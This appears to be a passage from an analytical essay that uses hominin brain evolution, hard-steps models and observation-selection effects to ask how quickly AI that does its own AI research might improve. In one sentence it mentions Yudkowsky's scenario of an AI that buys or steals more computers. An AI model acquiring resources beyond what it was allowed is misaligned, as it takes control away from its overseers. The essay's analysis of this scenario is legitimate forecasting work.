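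The measurements behind that ceiling came from 12 British women. Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023), in *Take it to the limit*, combined 12 studies of 303 women and found no sign of a common ceiling. Average energy use went above 2.1 times the resting rate in four of the studies, and the average across all of them rose steadily instead of levelling off. They calculated that if birth began only when the fetus's needs passed that ceiling, the typical newborn would weigh 4.9 kg.

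Researchers still disagree about how to combine the two limits. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* accepts that human pregnancy is not unusually short but argues that the dilemma is real. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* treats the birth canal as a hard limit that many babies never reach. Twins and triplets are born earlier and smaller than single babies, which suggests that energy also matters. Cordey and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from twins, reasoning that a mother who can supply two babies can presumably supply more than one baby needs.

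Most of this dispute concerns newborns, but about 70 per cent of the human brain's growth happens after birth. Evolution could have produced larger adult brains by extending that growth, without making birth harder, but the extra growth would still need energy. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) says the brain uses 60 per cent of a newborn's energy, and *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* reports that mothers reach their highest sustained energy use while breastfeeding, not while pregnant.

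Yudkowsky thinks difficult births explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size. He doubts that they explain the actual size of our heads, because many people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived. But that shows only that larger heads aren't usually fatal. Even a slight increase in deaths could keep the average from rising if the benefits of a larger brain were also slight. Difficult births and the brain's energy needs probably added to the disadvantages of each increase in brain size without setting a fixed maximum.

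### Wires, delays and noise

Large brains would have problems even if food were unlimited and birth were easy. Neurons send electrical pulses along thin fibres called axons, and in a larger brain the pulses have further to go. Thicker axons carry them faster, but in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian explains that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes the pulses only about 40 per cent faster.

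The speed of a pulse therefore rises roughly with the square root of the axon's width. A brain with three times the volume would be 1.44 times as wide, so pulses between distant areas would have to travel 1.44 times as fast to arrive as quickly, and the axons carrying them would have to be 2.1 times as thick. Since each of these axons would also be longer, it would use three times as much energy and take up six times as much space. If the brain also had three times as many of them, together they would take up almost nineteen times as much space.

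In larger species, axons are thicker, but not by enough to prevent longer delays, and each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi thinks this is why large brains divide into specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them. He doesn't see this specialisation as a sign of intelligence, but the few long connections do seem to matter for intelligence. In 2009, Martijn van den Heuvel found that people with more direct paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs.

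Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but they can't shrink much further. Pulses depend on ion channels, tiny valves in the cell membrane that heat can open by accident. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in an axon only 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one can set off a false pulse. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

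Balasubramanian and Laughlin both expect diminishing returns from adding neurons. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit, which is consistent with elephants having brains three times as heavy as ours. But disadvantages that grow gradually can't by themselves explain why human brains stopped at about 1,400 cm³ instead of 1,000 or 2,000. The physics makes diminishing returns likely, but we don't know how quickly they diminish, because nobody has measured how much the delays reduce intelligence.

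### When more intelligence brings no more children

Brains may also have stopped growing because cleverer people no longer had more surviving children. Bostrom and Sandberg mention that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies. Societies with contraception and long schooling are a poor guide to the Stone Age, but the correlation shows that intelligence can lose its reproductive advantage without becoming harder to produce.

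Culture could have reduced that advantage much earlier, because someone who can copy a good fish-hook doesn't have to be able to invent one. DeSilva and colleagues used this idea to explain a drop in brain size 3,000 years ago. The evidence for that drop is weak, but the same process might have stopped brain growth long before then. Cooperation also made brains smaller in the brain-growth simulations.

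But hominins made stone tools for more than two million years while their brains were growing, so culture doesn't always stop brain growth. Having more knowledge to learn also makes it more useful to be a good learner. For culture to explain why growth stopped, it would have had to start reducing the need for thinking more than it increased the benefits of thinking about 300,000 years ago, and there is no direct evidence that it did.

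### Which limits would also bind a computer

| Limit on brains | Equivalent for a computer |
|---|---|
| Width of the birth canal | None |
| Energy from food | Electricity, in far larger amounts |
| Wiring and signal delay | The same problem, over much longer distances |
| Noise in small parts | The same problem, but engineers can change the parts or correct the errors |
| Fewer extra children from extra intelligence | None, though customers may stop paying for more |
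| Culture in place of thinking | Partial: a system with good tools may need less ability of its own |

The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while a large data centre can draw 100 million watts, enough to power five million brains. The data centre's energy still costs money, but it doesn't have to come from a single body.

Of the limits on brains, delay applies most directly to computers. A pulse travelling at 10 metres per second, a moderate speed for an axon, takes a hundredth of a second to cross 10 cm of brain. In the same time, light in an optical fibre travels about 2,000 km, so a computer that worked at the pace of a brain could spread across a continent. But chips perform billions of steps per second, and in a billionth of a second the light travels only 20 cm. Designers of large AI systems must arrange the chips to limit this delay, much as neurons that work together are grouped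 in large brains.

If brains stopped growing mainly because of wiring and signal delay, the plateau in brain size would be a reason to worry about hardware. But of the possible causes, these two explain the timing least well, because they had been getting worse throughout the three million years of growth.

### A test for improving on evolution

People can sometimes improve on an evolved design, and Bostrom and Sandberg propose a test for when to expect it. They wrote it for changes to human beings, such as drugs that improve memory. For any proposed improvement, they ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody has a good answer, the change may well have a hidden drawback. They accept three kinds of answer:

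- Trade-offs have changed. Our ancestors often went hungry and had no surgeons. With plentiful food and caesarean sections, a somewhat larger brain might now be worth its costs.
- Our values conflict with evolution's results. Selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, but people may want to be better at mathematics even if it brings them no more children.
- Evolution faces restrictions. It can't make silicon chips, it can't pass through designs that are worse than the current one, and it may not have had enough time.

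The appendix illustrates the second of these restrictions. People might well be better off without one, and a surgeon can remove it all at once. Selection can't remove it by shrinking it gradually, because a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected.

A variant with an advantage of 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. Brain size stayed flat for only about 12,000 generations. That was plenty of time for it to change, because selection could work on existing variants. But if better designs depended on a series of new mutations of this strength, each needing the one before, there was barely time for one step. Flat brain size is therefore very weak evidence about whether better designs had become harder to find.

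All three answers apply to AI. It doesn't depend on food or birth, its developers don't want it to have offspring, and it runs on materials that no animal can grow. Evolution's failure to produce greater intelligence is therefore weak evidence that engineers will fail too, though it is no evidence that they will succeed. Bostrom and Sandberg warn against assuming that evolution's restrictions leave easy improvements, since evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers can't do with the best technology.

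### How close the brain is to physical limits

Cannell thinks evolution has left little room for improvement in the brain's hardware. His post *Brain Efficiency* compares the brain with physical limits on energy, space and speed, among other measures. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which followed a contest over his claims, summarises the most radical one, that no physical device could beat the brain on speed, energy efficiency or memory bandwidth without doing worse on another of the three.

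If Cannell is right, AI hardware that matches the brain's efficiency will already have used up most of the possible gains, and later progress will be slower. He also thinks an efficient brain can't be doing much more computation than existing chips, so human-level AI should be feasible soon.

Much of the dispute concerns energy. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, called the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. With 20 watts, a brain working at this limit could erase 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, based on 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, firing 100 times a second. If each operation needed only one erased bit, the brain would be using 670,000 times the minimum energy. This is close to the factor of a million that Yudkowsky claimed in 2021.

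Cannell objects that a connection between neurons does much more than switch one bit. It combines signals of varying strength, which takes far more energy, and the brain must also carry those signals from place to place. He adds that erasing a bit reliably takes many times the theoretical minimum energy. Suppose, for illustration, that one operation counts as 10,000 bits and that each bit needs 50 times the minimum. The gap then shrinks from a factor of 670,000 to 1.3. The answer depends almost entirely on these conversion factors. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that Cannell's analysis of energy is flawed.

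Even if Cannell is completely right about energy, a limit on efficiency is not a limit on size, and a developer can build a system that uses a million times as much energy as a brain. *Brain Efficiency* also does not directly address software efficiency, meaning how well the brain's learned algorithms suit important tasks. A brain capable of 10^16 operations per second still struggles with long multiplication, so efficient hardware can be very inefficient at a particular job. One reply to the post starts from algorithms as capable as the brain's instead of hardware as efficient as the brain's. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion likewise begins with better algorithms on computers that the AI already has or can rent.

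Cannell believes that the brain's general method of learning is also close to optimal. The biologist Gerhard Roth says in *The Limits of Intelligence* that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic arrangement of circuits for tasks such as navigation and memory. This offers some support for Cannell's view, since it may mean that the design can't be improved much. But evolution had to build all of these brains from neurons, through small changes that each worked. The shared arrangement shows what evolution tends to produce under those limits, which engineers don't face.

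A rat's brain is a further problem for Cannell. It has much the same kinds of cells as a human brain, so it would probably look nearly as efficient in energy and speed. Someone could have concluded from this that nothing much cleverer than a rat was possible. Cannell would answer that humans gained mostly from larger brains, language and culture. That is a fair answer, but it means that hardware that was already efficient still left room for a great deal of improvement.

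### The least intelligent species that could do it

Some people argue that much greater intelligence must be possible because humans are roughly the least intelligent species that could build a civilisation, a claim Bostrom made in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Evolution raised intelligence over millions of years, while people went from the first farms to computers in only about 12,000 years. So the first species clever enough to build a civilisation would do so before it evolved much further.

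The history of farming doesn't fit this idea neatly. People had lived in the Fertile Crescent, in the Middle East, for at least 40,000 years before anyone there grew wheat. Then, starting about 12,000 years ago, ten or more groups took up farming independently. Some, such as those in Mexico and the Middle East, had no contact with each other. It's very unlikely that they all evolved the necessary intelligence at the same time. More likely, their common ancestors already had it, and something else delayed farming.

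Climate is the obvious candidate to explain when farming began. In 2001, Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that farming was impossible during the last ice age because the climate was dry and changed abruptly, and plants had little carbon dioxide. Once the ice age ended, growing seasons became reliable in many places at once.

Defenders of the claim can point to the previous warm period, which ended about 115,000 years ago. *Homo sapiens* already existed and left no trace of farming, although the warm period lasted well over 10,000 years. Perhaps those people were slightly less intelligent than their descendants, but they may also have had too little accumulated knowledge, or too few people to need farms. Even if they were intelligent enough to farm, a delay of 100,000 years is only 3 per cent of the time since *Australopithecus afarensis*, so "roughly the least intelligent"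 could still be true.

The flat stretch in brain size is a more serious objection. The claim that civilisation began when our ancestors were just intelligent enough for it assumes that their intelligence was still rising when they crossed the threshold. If intelligence had already stopped rising along with brain size, the level at which it stopped depended on factors such as food, childbirth and the number of surviving children. That level could have been well above the minimum for civilisation, and our ancestors might have stayed there until the climate improved.

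Humans are probably well below the highest intelligence possible, because there is no reason that the limits hip size and food supply put on brain growth would fall exactly where better thinking becomes impossible. Each step above the human level could still be harder than the last.

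## Why observers always find that evolution succeeded

We could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, because a planet that never got beyond bacteria has nobody to ask how hard the next step was. The evolution of intelligence on Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that intelligence isn't very hard to evolve. This is an observation selection effect, which occurs when the conditions needed for someone to observe something also limit what they can observe.

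Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme possibilities. In one, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10^1000 produces it. In both cases, everyone who checks finds that evolution produced their ancestors.

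Shulman points out in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that sonar is different. Bats and dolphins have it, but humans could have evolved without it. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet that had none. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that sonar evolves on every planet like ours and that it evolves on only 1 per cent of them. Finding sonar here makes the first theory a hundred times as likely as the second. Finding intelligence here doesn't favour either of the corresponding theories about intelligence, at least on this way of reasoning.

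This selection effect most weakens the simple argument that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because evolution produced humans. The argument about slope depends on how long each stage took, so selection effects weaken it only if they also distort the timing. They can do so, but much more for some stages than for others.

### Two locks in two hours

Yudkowsky gives an example with two locks. Lock A takes between 0 and 200 hours to open and lock B takes between 0 and 20, with every time in each range equally likely. Many people try to open both locks, one after the other, within 2 hours. About one in 2,000 succeeds, and we hear only from those who do.

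The chance that lock A takes between 1.2 and 1.3 hours is 0.1/200, or 1 in 2,000. The chance that lock B takes between 0.4 and 0.5 hours is 0.1/20, or 1 in 200. Both happen in 1 in 400,000 attempts on average. If we swap the two times, each lock's chance stays the same, so the combined chance does too. The successful lockpickers are therefore just as likely to have spent longer on the easier lock as on the harder one. On average, they spend 40 minutes on each lock and have 40 minutes left. If lock A took up to 20,000 hours, a hundredth as many people would succeed, but they would still spend an average of 40 minutes on each lock.

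In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, Hanson (1998) applied this reasoning to the history of life. In his version, each person has one hour to open five locks, which take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Among those who succeed, the two easiest locks take roughly their usual time, while the other three each take between 0.2 and 0.25 hours. So a step that took very little of the available time was probably easy, but a step that took a large share of it could have been moderately hard or almost impossible.

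### Counting the strokes of luck

The physicist Brandon Carter began this line of argument in 1983, as *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) explains. Carter noticed that humans had taken about as long to evolve, within a factor of two, as the sun will last. He saw no reason why these two lengths of time should normally be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than any planet has, and that we are among the rare exceptions.

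Carter attributed the delay to a few hard steps, evolutionary transitions whose expected waiting time exceeds the time available. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he calls such a step "against the odds within the allowed time". If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^n.

This limits how many there were. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through. The table shows how often intelligence would appear this early on planets where it appears at all.

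| Hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish this early |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | about 1 in 5 billion |

If each small improvement in brains had been a separate stroke of luck, we would almost certainly have appeared much closer to the end of Earth's habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that selection effects can't have sped up the whole evolution of intelligence through hundreds or thousands of lucky steps. The evolutionary record could still include a few large ones.

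### Was one of them between apes and humans?

Hard steps should be spread out fairly evenly. With five of them in 5.6 billion years, the average gap would be about 930 million years. The chance that a particular step takes less than x billion years is

1 − (1 − x/5.6)^5.

This is about 0.5 per cent for the 6 million years since the split from chimpanzees, and only about 4 per cent even for the 50 million years that Yudkowsky allows for the whole path from mouse-like ancestors. He therefore considers the path from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* too short to be a plausible hard step. The origins of life and of complex cells are much better candidates, because each could have taken hundreds of millions of years.

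But this calculation assumes that the wait began when ape-like ancestors appeared. The decisive change might instead have been possible in any animal with a fairly large brain, but so improbable that it never happens on most planets. In that case, the wait could have lasted hundreds of millions of years before ending in an African ape. Observers should expect the last hard step to be in their recent past, because nothing improbable has to happen between that step and their arrival.

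Shulman and Bostrom therefore make a weaker claim than Yudkowsky. They infer that there was at most one hard step in the last 6 million years, so there could have been one. In 1983, Carter proposed two hard steps, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Every list of hard steps that Mills and colleagues surveyed includes the origin of *Homo sapiens*. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code together with symbolic language.

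A single hard step can't explain three million years of brain growth, especially if brains grew independently in several lineages, but it could explain something like language. In that case, skulls would show that evolution found larger brains easily, even though the most important change depended on extraordinary luck. We can therefore be fairly confident that selection effects don't distort the record of brain size, but less confident about the growth in human ability.

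The inference from a short interval also becomes weaker if progress can be lost. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends Carter's model with catastrophes that can undo an earlier transition. In the lock example, suppose that once lock A is open, an alarm could end the attempt at any moment. Most people who succeed will have opened lock B quickly, however hard it was. In the same way, if early hominins were likely to die out within a few million years, any that reached human intelligence had to get there fast.

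Most hominin species died out, so this possibility deserves some weight. But if the last stretch was very hard, we would expect many failed starts before the successful one, unless starts were also rare. No one has found fossils of large-brained apes from before the hominins.

### Does existing count as evidence?

How much evolution's success proves also depends on a dispute about probability. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as members of civilisations that evolved. Everyone in that group finds that evolution succeeded, however rarely it does, so this finding alone is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve.

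Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours theories in which more observers like you exist. Shulman illustrates its appeal with a radio show that tosses a coin, then phones one listener if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. On this view, existing is like getting the call. A critic can reply that the listener would exist even if the phone didn't ring, whereas you could never have observed that you didn't exist.

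Shulman and Bostrom's easy scenario produces 10^1000 times as many civilisations as their hard one, so self-indication makes it 10^1000 times as likely. Even if the biological evidence favoured the hard scenario by a factor of 10^24, the easy one would still be 10^976 times as likely.

Two observations moderate this result: humans appeared late in Earth's history, and we see no sign of aliens. We would expect neither if intelligence evolved quickly almost everywhere. Self-indication therefore allows intelligence to be somewhat rare, but not nearly as rare as one planet in 10^1000. It also implies that the universe certainly contains infinitely many observers like us, as long as we start by giving that idea any positive probability.

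Some people accept these consequences. But a rule that can override almost any discovery in biology is a poor basis for a forecast, so we should also ask how strong the evolutionary argument is without it. Shulman and Bostrom think self-indication strongly supports the argument, while self-sampling gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. Under self-sampling, the best evidence comes from animals that didn't have to exist for us to be here.

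### Crows, octopuses and elephants

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows separated from our lineage about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from our lineage about 100 million years ago. They use tools, have some sense of number and can pass a mirror test of self-recognition.

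None of these animals is an ancestor of ours, so human observers could have existed without them. When several lineages evolve a similar ability independently (convergent evolution), the ability was probably not a fluke. The path from a simple nervous system to something like a crow's intelligence is therefore unlikely to have contained a hard step. This leaves little reason to suspect that better brains became much harder to find over a large part of the path to human intelligence, including hundreds of millions of years for which timing alone is weak evidence.

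Shulman sees three ways to interpret the evidence. Human intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from such beginnings. A hard step may separate these animals' intelligence from ours. Or the common ancestor may have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend, so all its descendants benefited from one stroke of luck.

The ancestor could have been special without looking it. Humans, octopuses and flies have very different eyes, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same genes to control eye development, which they inherited from a common ancestor. An equally obscure feature of early neurons might have made larger brains possible. If so, crows and octopuses both benefited from the same stroke of luck, and their large brains are not fully independent successes.

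Timing might not reveal such luck either. *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, a post on Hanson's blog, distinguishes steps that a system can keep attempting from "try-once" steps, which it can attempt only once. The first successful nervous system may have been a try-once step. If it quickly filled every niche, a better design would have had no room to start. Evolution would then get stuck on planets where the first design was poor, but progress without unusual delay where it was good.

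Shulman's second interpretation is also hard to rule out, because we know of no other lineage that independently reached human-level intelligence. The lack of another such lineage would be good evidence that this intelligence is hard to evolve if other species had been free to evolve it, but the first species to do so may usually displace its rivals, as humans may have done with other hominins. Crow and octopus intelligence might also depend on methods that don't scale up, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to doing science.

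Even crows and elephants are not fully independent tests, because they share a planet. If cleverer land animals could thrive only after the asteroid impact 66 million years ago removed the large dinosaurs, both lineages benefited from the same accident. This objection applies less to octopuses, and it would have little relevance to AI anyway, because building AI doesn't depend on such an accident.

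The possibility of a lucky ancestor matters more because, like Hanson's comparison of brains with metabolism, it suggests that AI systems with a different kind of design might not improve as easily. But people trying to build AI can study real brains. Yudkowsky argues that even if evolution needed incredible luck to produce mice, engineers who got stuck below the level of a mouse could take one apart and copy what they found.

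### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They think humans appeared late because Earth wasn't suitable for them earlier. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere probably didn't stay above that level until 420 to 400 million years ago, about 91 per cent of the way through Earth's history so far. An open fire needs even more, about 88 per cent of today's level. Carter had found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed intelligence for so long, but a lack of oxygen is a good explanation.

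They also doubt that a step must be improbable just because it seems to have happened only once. Plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event. Then they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If its branch had appeared a billion years earlier and died out, we would probably not know it had existed.

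One lineage's success can also hide other attempts. Early photosynthetic bacteria may have outcompeted later rivals before they could get established. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have "pulled up the ladder" on other hominins in the same way.

They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and their alternative also needs support. It assumes, for example, that the rise in oxygen was likely, but Earth might have been lucky with its geology. They propose looking at the atmospheres of other Earth-like planets. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on older ones, photosynthesis and the rise in oxygen were probably not hard steps. That still wouldn't show how often animals become intelligent. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes the criticism as serious enough to have reduced the impact of "grabby aliens", a 2021 model of expanding civilisations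 by Hanson and colleagues that relies on a disputed assumption about how evolution proceeds.

Even if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, luck may still have played a part, because one hard step between early land animals and humans remains quite possible. On these dates, humans appeared about 400 million years into a suitable period of roughly 1.5 billion years. Among planets where intelligence appears during such a period, it would appear this early on 27 per cent if the period contained one hard step, 7 per cent if it contained two and 2 per cent if it contained three.

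Their account also changes how to interpret long intervals. If a lack of oxygen held life back for billions of years, the delay doesn't measure how hard the evolutionary search was, and comparing it with the few million years of hominin evolution would exaggerate how easy the later progress was. Comparisons within the hominin line avoid this problem because oxygen had been sufficient for hundreds of millions of years before the first *Australopithecus*.

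## From evolution's curve to AI that improves AI

Natural selection acted on hominin brains from outside. Smarter hominins did not make useful mutations more common or make selection among them more effective. By contrast, when an AI system does AI research, each improvement also improves the search for the next one. A small model covering both cases shows what steady progress under outside pressure implies for a mind that searches for its own improvements.

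### Outside pressure and feedback

Let I be a mind's ability, P the search effort that goes into improving it per unit of time, and a the steepness with which difficulty rises. Then

dI/dt = P·I^(−a).

If a is 0, a unit of search adds the same amount of ability at every level. If a is 1, a unit adds half as much once ability has doubled. If a is negative, a unit adds more as ability rises.

If P is constant and ability starts near zero, ability grows in proportion to t^(1/(1+a)), where t is time, so a straight line on the graph implies a = 0. If the mind does the searching itself, and doubling its ability doubles the search, then P = I and the equation becomes dI/dt = I^(1−a).

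| a | r | Growth under constant search | Growth when P = I | Length of each doubling when P = I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | t² | infinite in a finite time | 0.71 times the last |
| 0 | 1 | t | exponential | same as the last |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | t^(2/3) | t² | 1.4 times the last |
| 1 | 0.5 | t^(1/2) | t | twice the last |

The number r is how many times ability doubles each time cumulative search doubles. If the rate of search is constant, cumulative search is proportional to time, so r is the exponent on t in the third column, which is 1/(1+a).

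Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that take over all research on AI software while the stock of computers stays fixed. It illustrates the border at r = 1 with AI researchers who write papers. At first the computers can run one AI, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both examples, but progress speeds up only in the second, where the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

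Linear returns, with r = 1, fall on the border. Yudkowsky allows that stronger selection may explain all the acceleration in the fossils and that returns on selection may have been strictly linear. In this model, an AI with such returns would improve exponentially, with every doubling taking the same time, but that time could be short or long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) calculates that intelligence growing by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty.

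Change can also be rapid for a while when r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, yet software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Progress slows much more sharply if r is very low. The fitness of the bacteria in Lenski's flasks followed a power law with an exponent of 0.095. If a mind had that value of r, each doubling would take about 740 times as long as the last.

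### If selection was getting stronger

All this assumes that selection pressure, P, was constant while hominins evolved, which the genetic evidence doesn't support. If P instead rose as t^m, ability would grow as t^((1+m)/(1+a)), which is linear when a = m. With m = 1, a perfectly steady record implies that a = 1 and r = 0.5. An AI on the same curve would improve only linearly, even though it did all its own research.

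Selection pressure doesn't have to increase much to produce this result. With m = 1, it only doubles between the middle and the end of the period. Even if ability didn't start near zero, it rises in a straight line when the pressure rises in proportion to I^a. If ability tripled, as brain size did, a tripling of the pressure would keep that line straight even with a difficulty of a = 1.

Yudkowsky considered the possibility that selection on brains became a thousand times stronger. If ability still tripled at a steady rate, a would be 6.3 and r about 0.14. The minimum advantage he sets for each mutation does not rule this out, because it is measured in offspring, not cognitive ability.

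Stronger selection need not have hidden anything, of course. Selection could have tripled while ability rose ninefold, which would again make returns linear.

### What counts as a unit of ability

Setting P equal to I means that doubling ability doubles the search, so I has to measure research output, which skull measurements don't capture.

Suppose research output is proportional to brain volume raised to the power g. If volume grew steadily under constant selection, output grew as t^g, so r equals g. If quadrupling brain volume only doubles research output, r is 0.5, and if doubling the volume quadruples output, r is 2. So even with constant selection and a perfect fossil record, steady growth in brain volume would be compatible with both slowing and explosive progress. No single value of g can cover the whole range of brain volumes, because *Australopithecus* did no research on learning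 algorithms.

Forethought uses a better unit for AI software, the amount of cognitive work that a fixed set of computers can do. By this measure, software has doubled if the same computers can run twice as many equally good AI researchers, or if a new ability increases output by as much. Cognitive work is hard to measure when the abilities are new, but it is the quantity that the feedback depends on.

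The model also assumes that the difficulty a is the same at every level, so it can't represent a sudden threshold like language or a barrier just above the human level. It treats search effort as the only input, although AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. And it holds hardware fixed, which makes the feedback weaker than in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the AI buys or steals more computers. If the number of computers rose in proportion to the AI's ability, P would be I², and a difficulty of a = 1 would allow exponential growth after all.

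### Can engineers do worse than evolution?

Even a reliable value of *a* for hominins would describe only how hard it was for natural selection to find better minds. Yudkowsky argues that the difficulty curve for human engineers should stay below the one for evolution, because engineers can plan ahead, reason backwards from a goal and apply general principles. He expects evolution to get stuck where engineers can carry on, not the reverse. He asks readers to imagine a car industry in which every 2 per cent improvement to the engine had only a 4 per cent chance of catching on and took a thousand generations to do so.

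The comparison is convincing about the height of the curve, but the argument about AI depends on its slope. Suppose evolution needed 1,000 units of effort for each of ten steps, while engineers need 1 unit for the first step, 2 for the second, 4 for the third and so on. The engineers need 512 units for the tenth step, so they need less effort than evolution at every step, even though their difficulty keeps doubling and evolution's stays constant. A limit on height would restrict the slope only once the engineers' curve approached evolution's, and we have no evolutionary curve above the human level to compare it with.

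Yudkowsky sees this gap and tests it with an example. He says he would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then needed another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years getting to *Homo erectus* and less than two million on the rest.

His opponent could reply that engineers have a huge advantage over evolution in the early stages and a smaller one near the end. If evolution took 600 million years to get from early nervous systems to *Homo erectus*, engineers who did it in 80 years would be 7.5 million times as fast. If they then took 90 years to do what evolution did in 1.8 million, they would be 20,000 times as fast, so their advantage would have shrunk by a factor of 375. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen, but thinks it improbable because no observation suggests that the two curves differ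 in that way. He also compares human intelligence to icing on a cake, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture. He argues that anyone who could build the shared architecture should be able to build the rest.

The icing argument is a good one about engineers who copy brains. The argument from the time ratio is weaker, because evolution's early slowness may be largely due to weak selection for intelligence or a lack of oxygen, rather than to the difficulty of evolving brains.

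Yudkowsky's appeal to improbability also rules out less than it seems to. He is right that any one irregularity is unlikely without evidence for it, but he also says the curves are bound to differ somewhere. He notes that complex cells and multicellular life may each have taken evolution about a billion years, while engineers have had no comparable trouble making complicated things out of complicated parts. If the curves can differ that much at one stage, they can differ at others. An AI could stall at any steep stretch above the human level, and a steep stretch somewhere in that range is much more likely than the particular one in the 80-and-90-year example.

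AI has not passed through a *Homo erectus* stage. Programs write essays and computer code, but no robot could live by hunting and making stone tools. Yudkowsky foresaw something like this. He says that if he learned the 80 and 90 years had really happened, he would conclude that engineers had matched *Homo erectus* by methods that did not extend to everything *Homo sapiens* can do, just as chess programs match human players without thinking like them. If AI acquires its skills in a different order from our ancestors, we can't place it on their curve to predict how steep the next part will be.

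### Which part of AI development resembles evolution?

The comparison also needs a counterpart in AI development to natural selection, and there are two candidates. One is training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a neural network's connections until the network does well at a task. The other is research, in which people invent the network's structure and training method.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues against the idea that an automated search will design a general intelligence from scratch, as evolution designed the brain, while its programmers have little idea how the result works. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as people can.) He prefers to compare the genome with a program's source code.

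| In humans | If evolution corresponds to training | If evolution corresponds to research |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers who write and test code |
| The genome | The trained network | The source code |
| Learning during a lifetime | What the network does after training | Training |

One of Byrnes's reasons is historical. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not search through thousands of random body plans. People also wrote every well-known learning algorithm themselves, apart from a few settings they tuned automatically.

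His other reason is that automated search works best for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. But a single run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, which makes testing millions of random variants impractical, and its principles are simple enough for people to work out. He acknowledges a partial exception in GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that picks up information from the text it is given by a method that training found and no one designed. He doubts that this kind of learning is enough for general intelligence. In a later review, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he still thinks human evolution is not a great analogy for AGI.

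Byrnes's version suits the argument about returns better than the version he rejects, although he offers it as a criticism of evolutionary analogies. If evolution corresponds to training, the hominin record is at most evidence about the effect of using more computing power in training. But AI that improves AI does research, so the argument works only if evolution corresponds to research. When AI systems take over that research, the engineers in the right-hand column will be programs, which is the feedback in the model.

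### One narrow channel between generations

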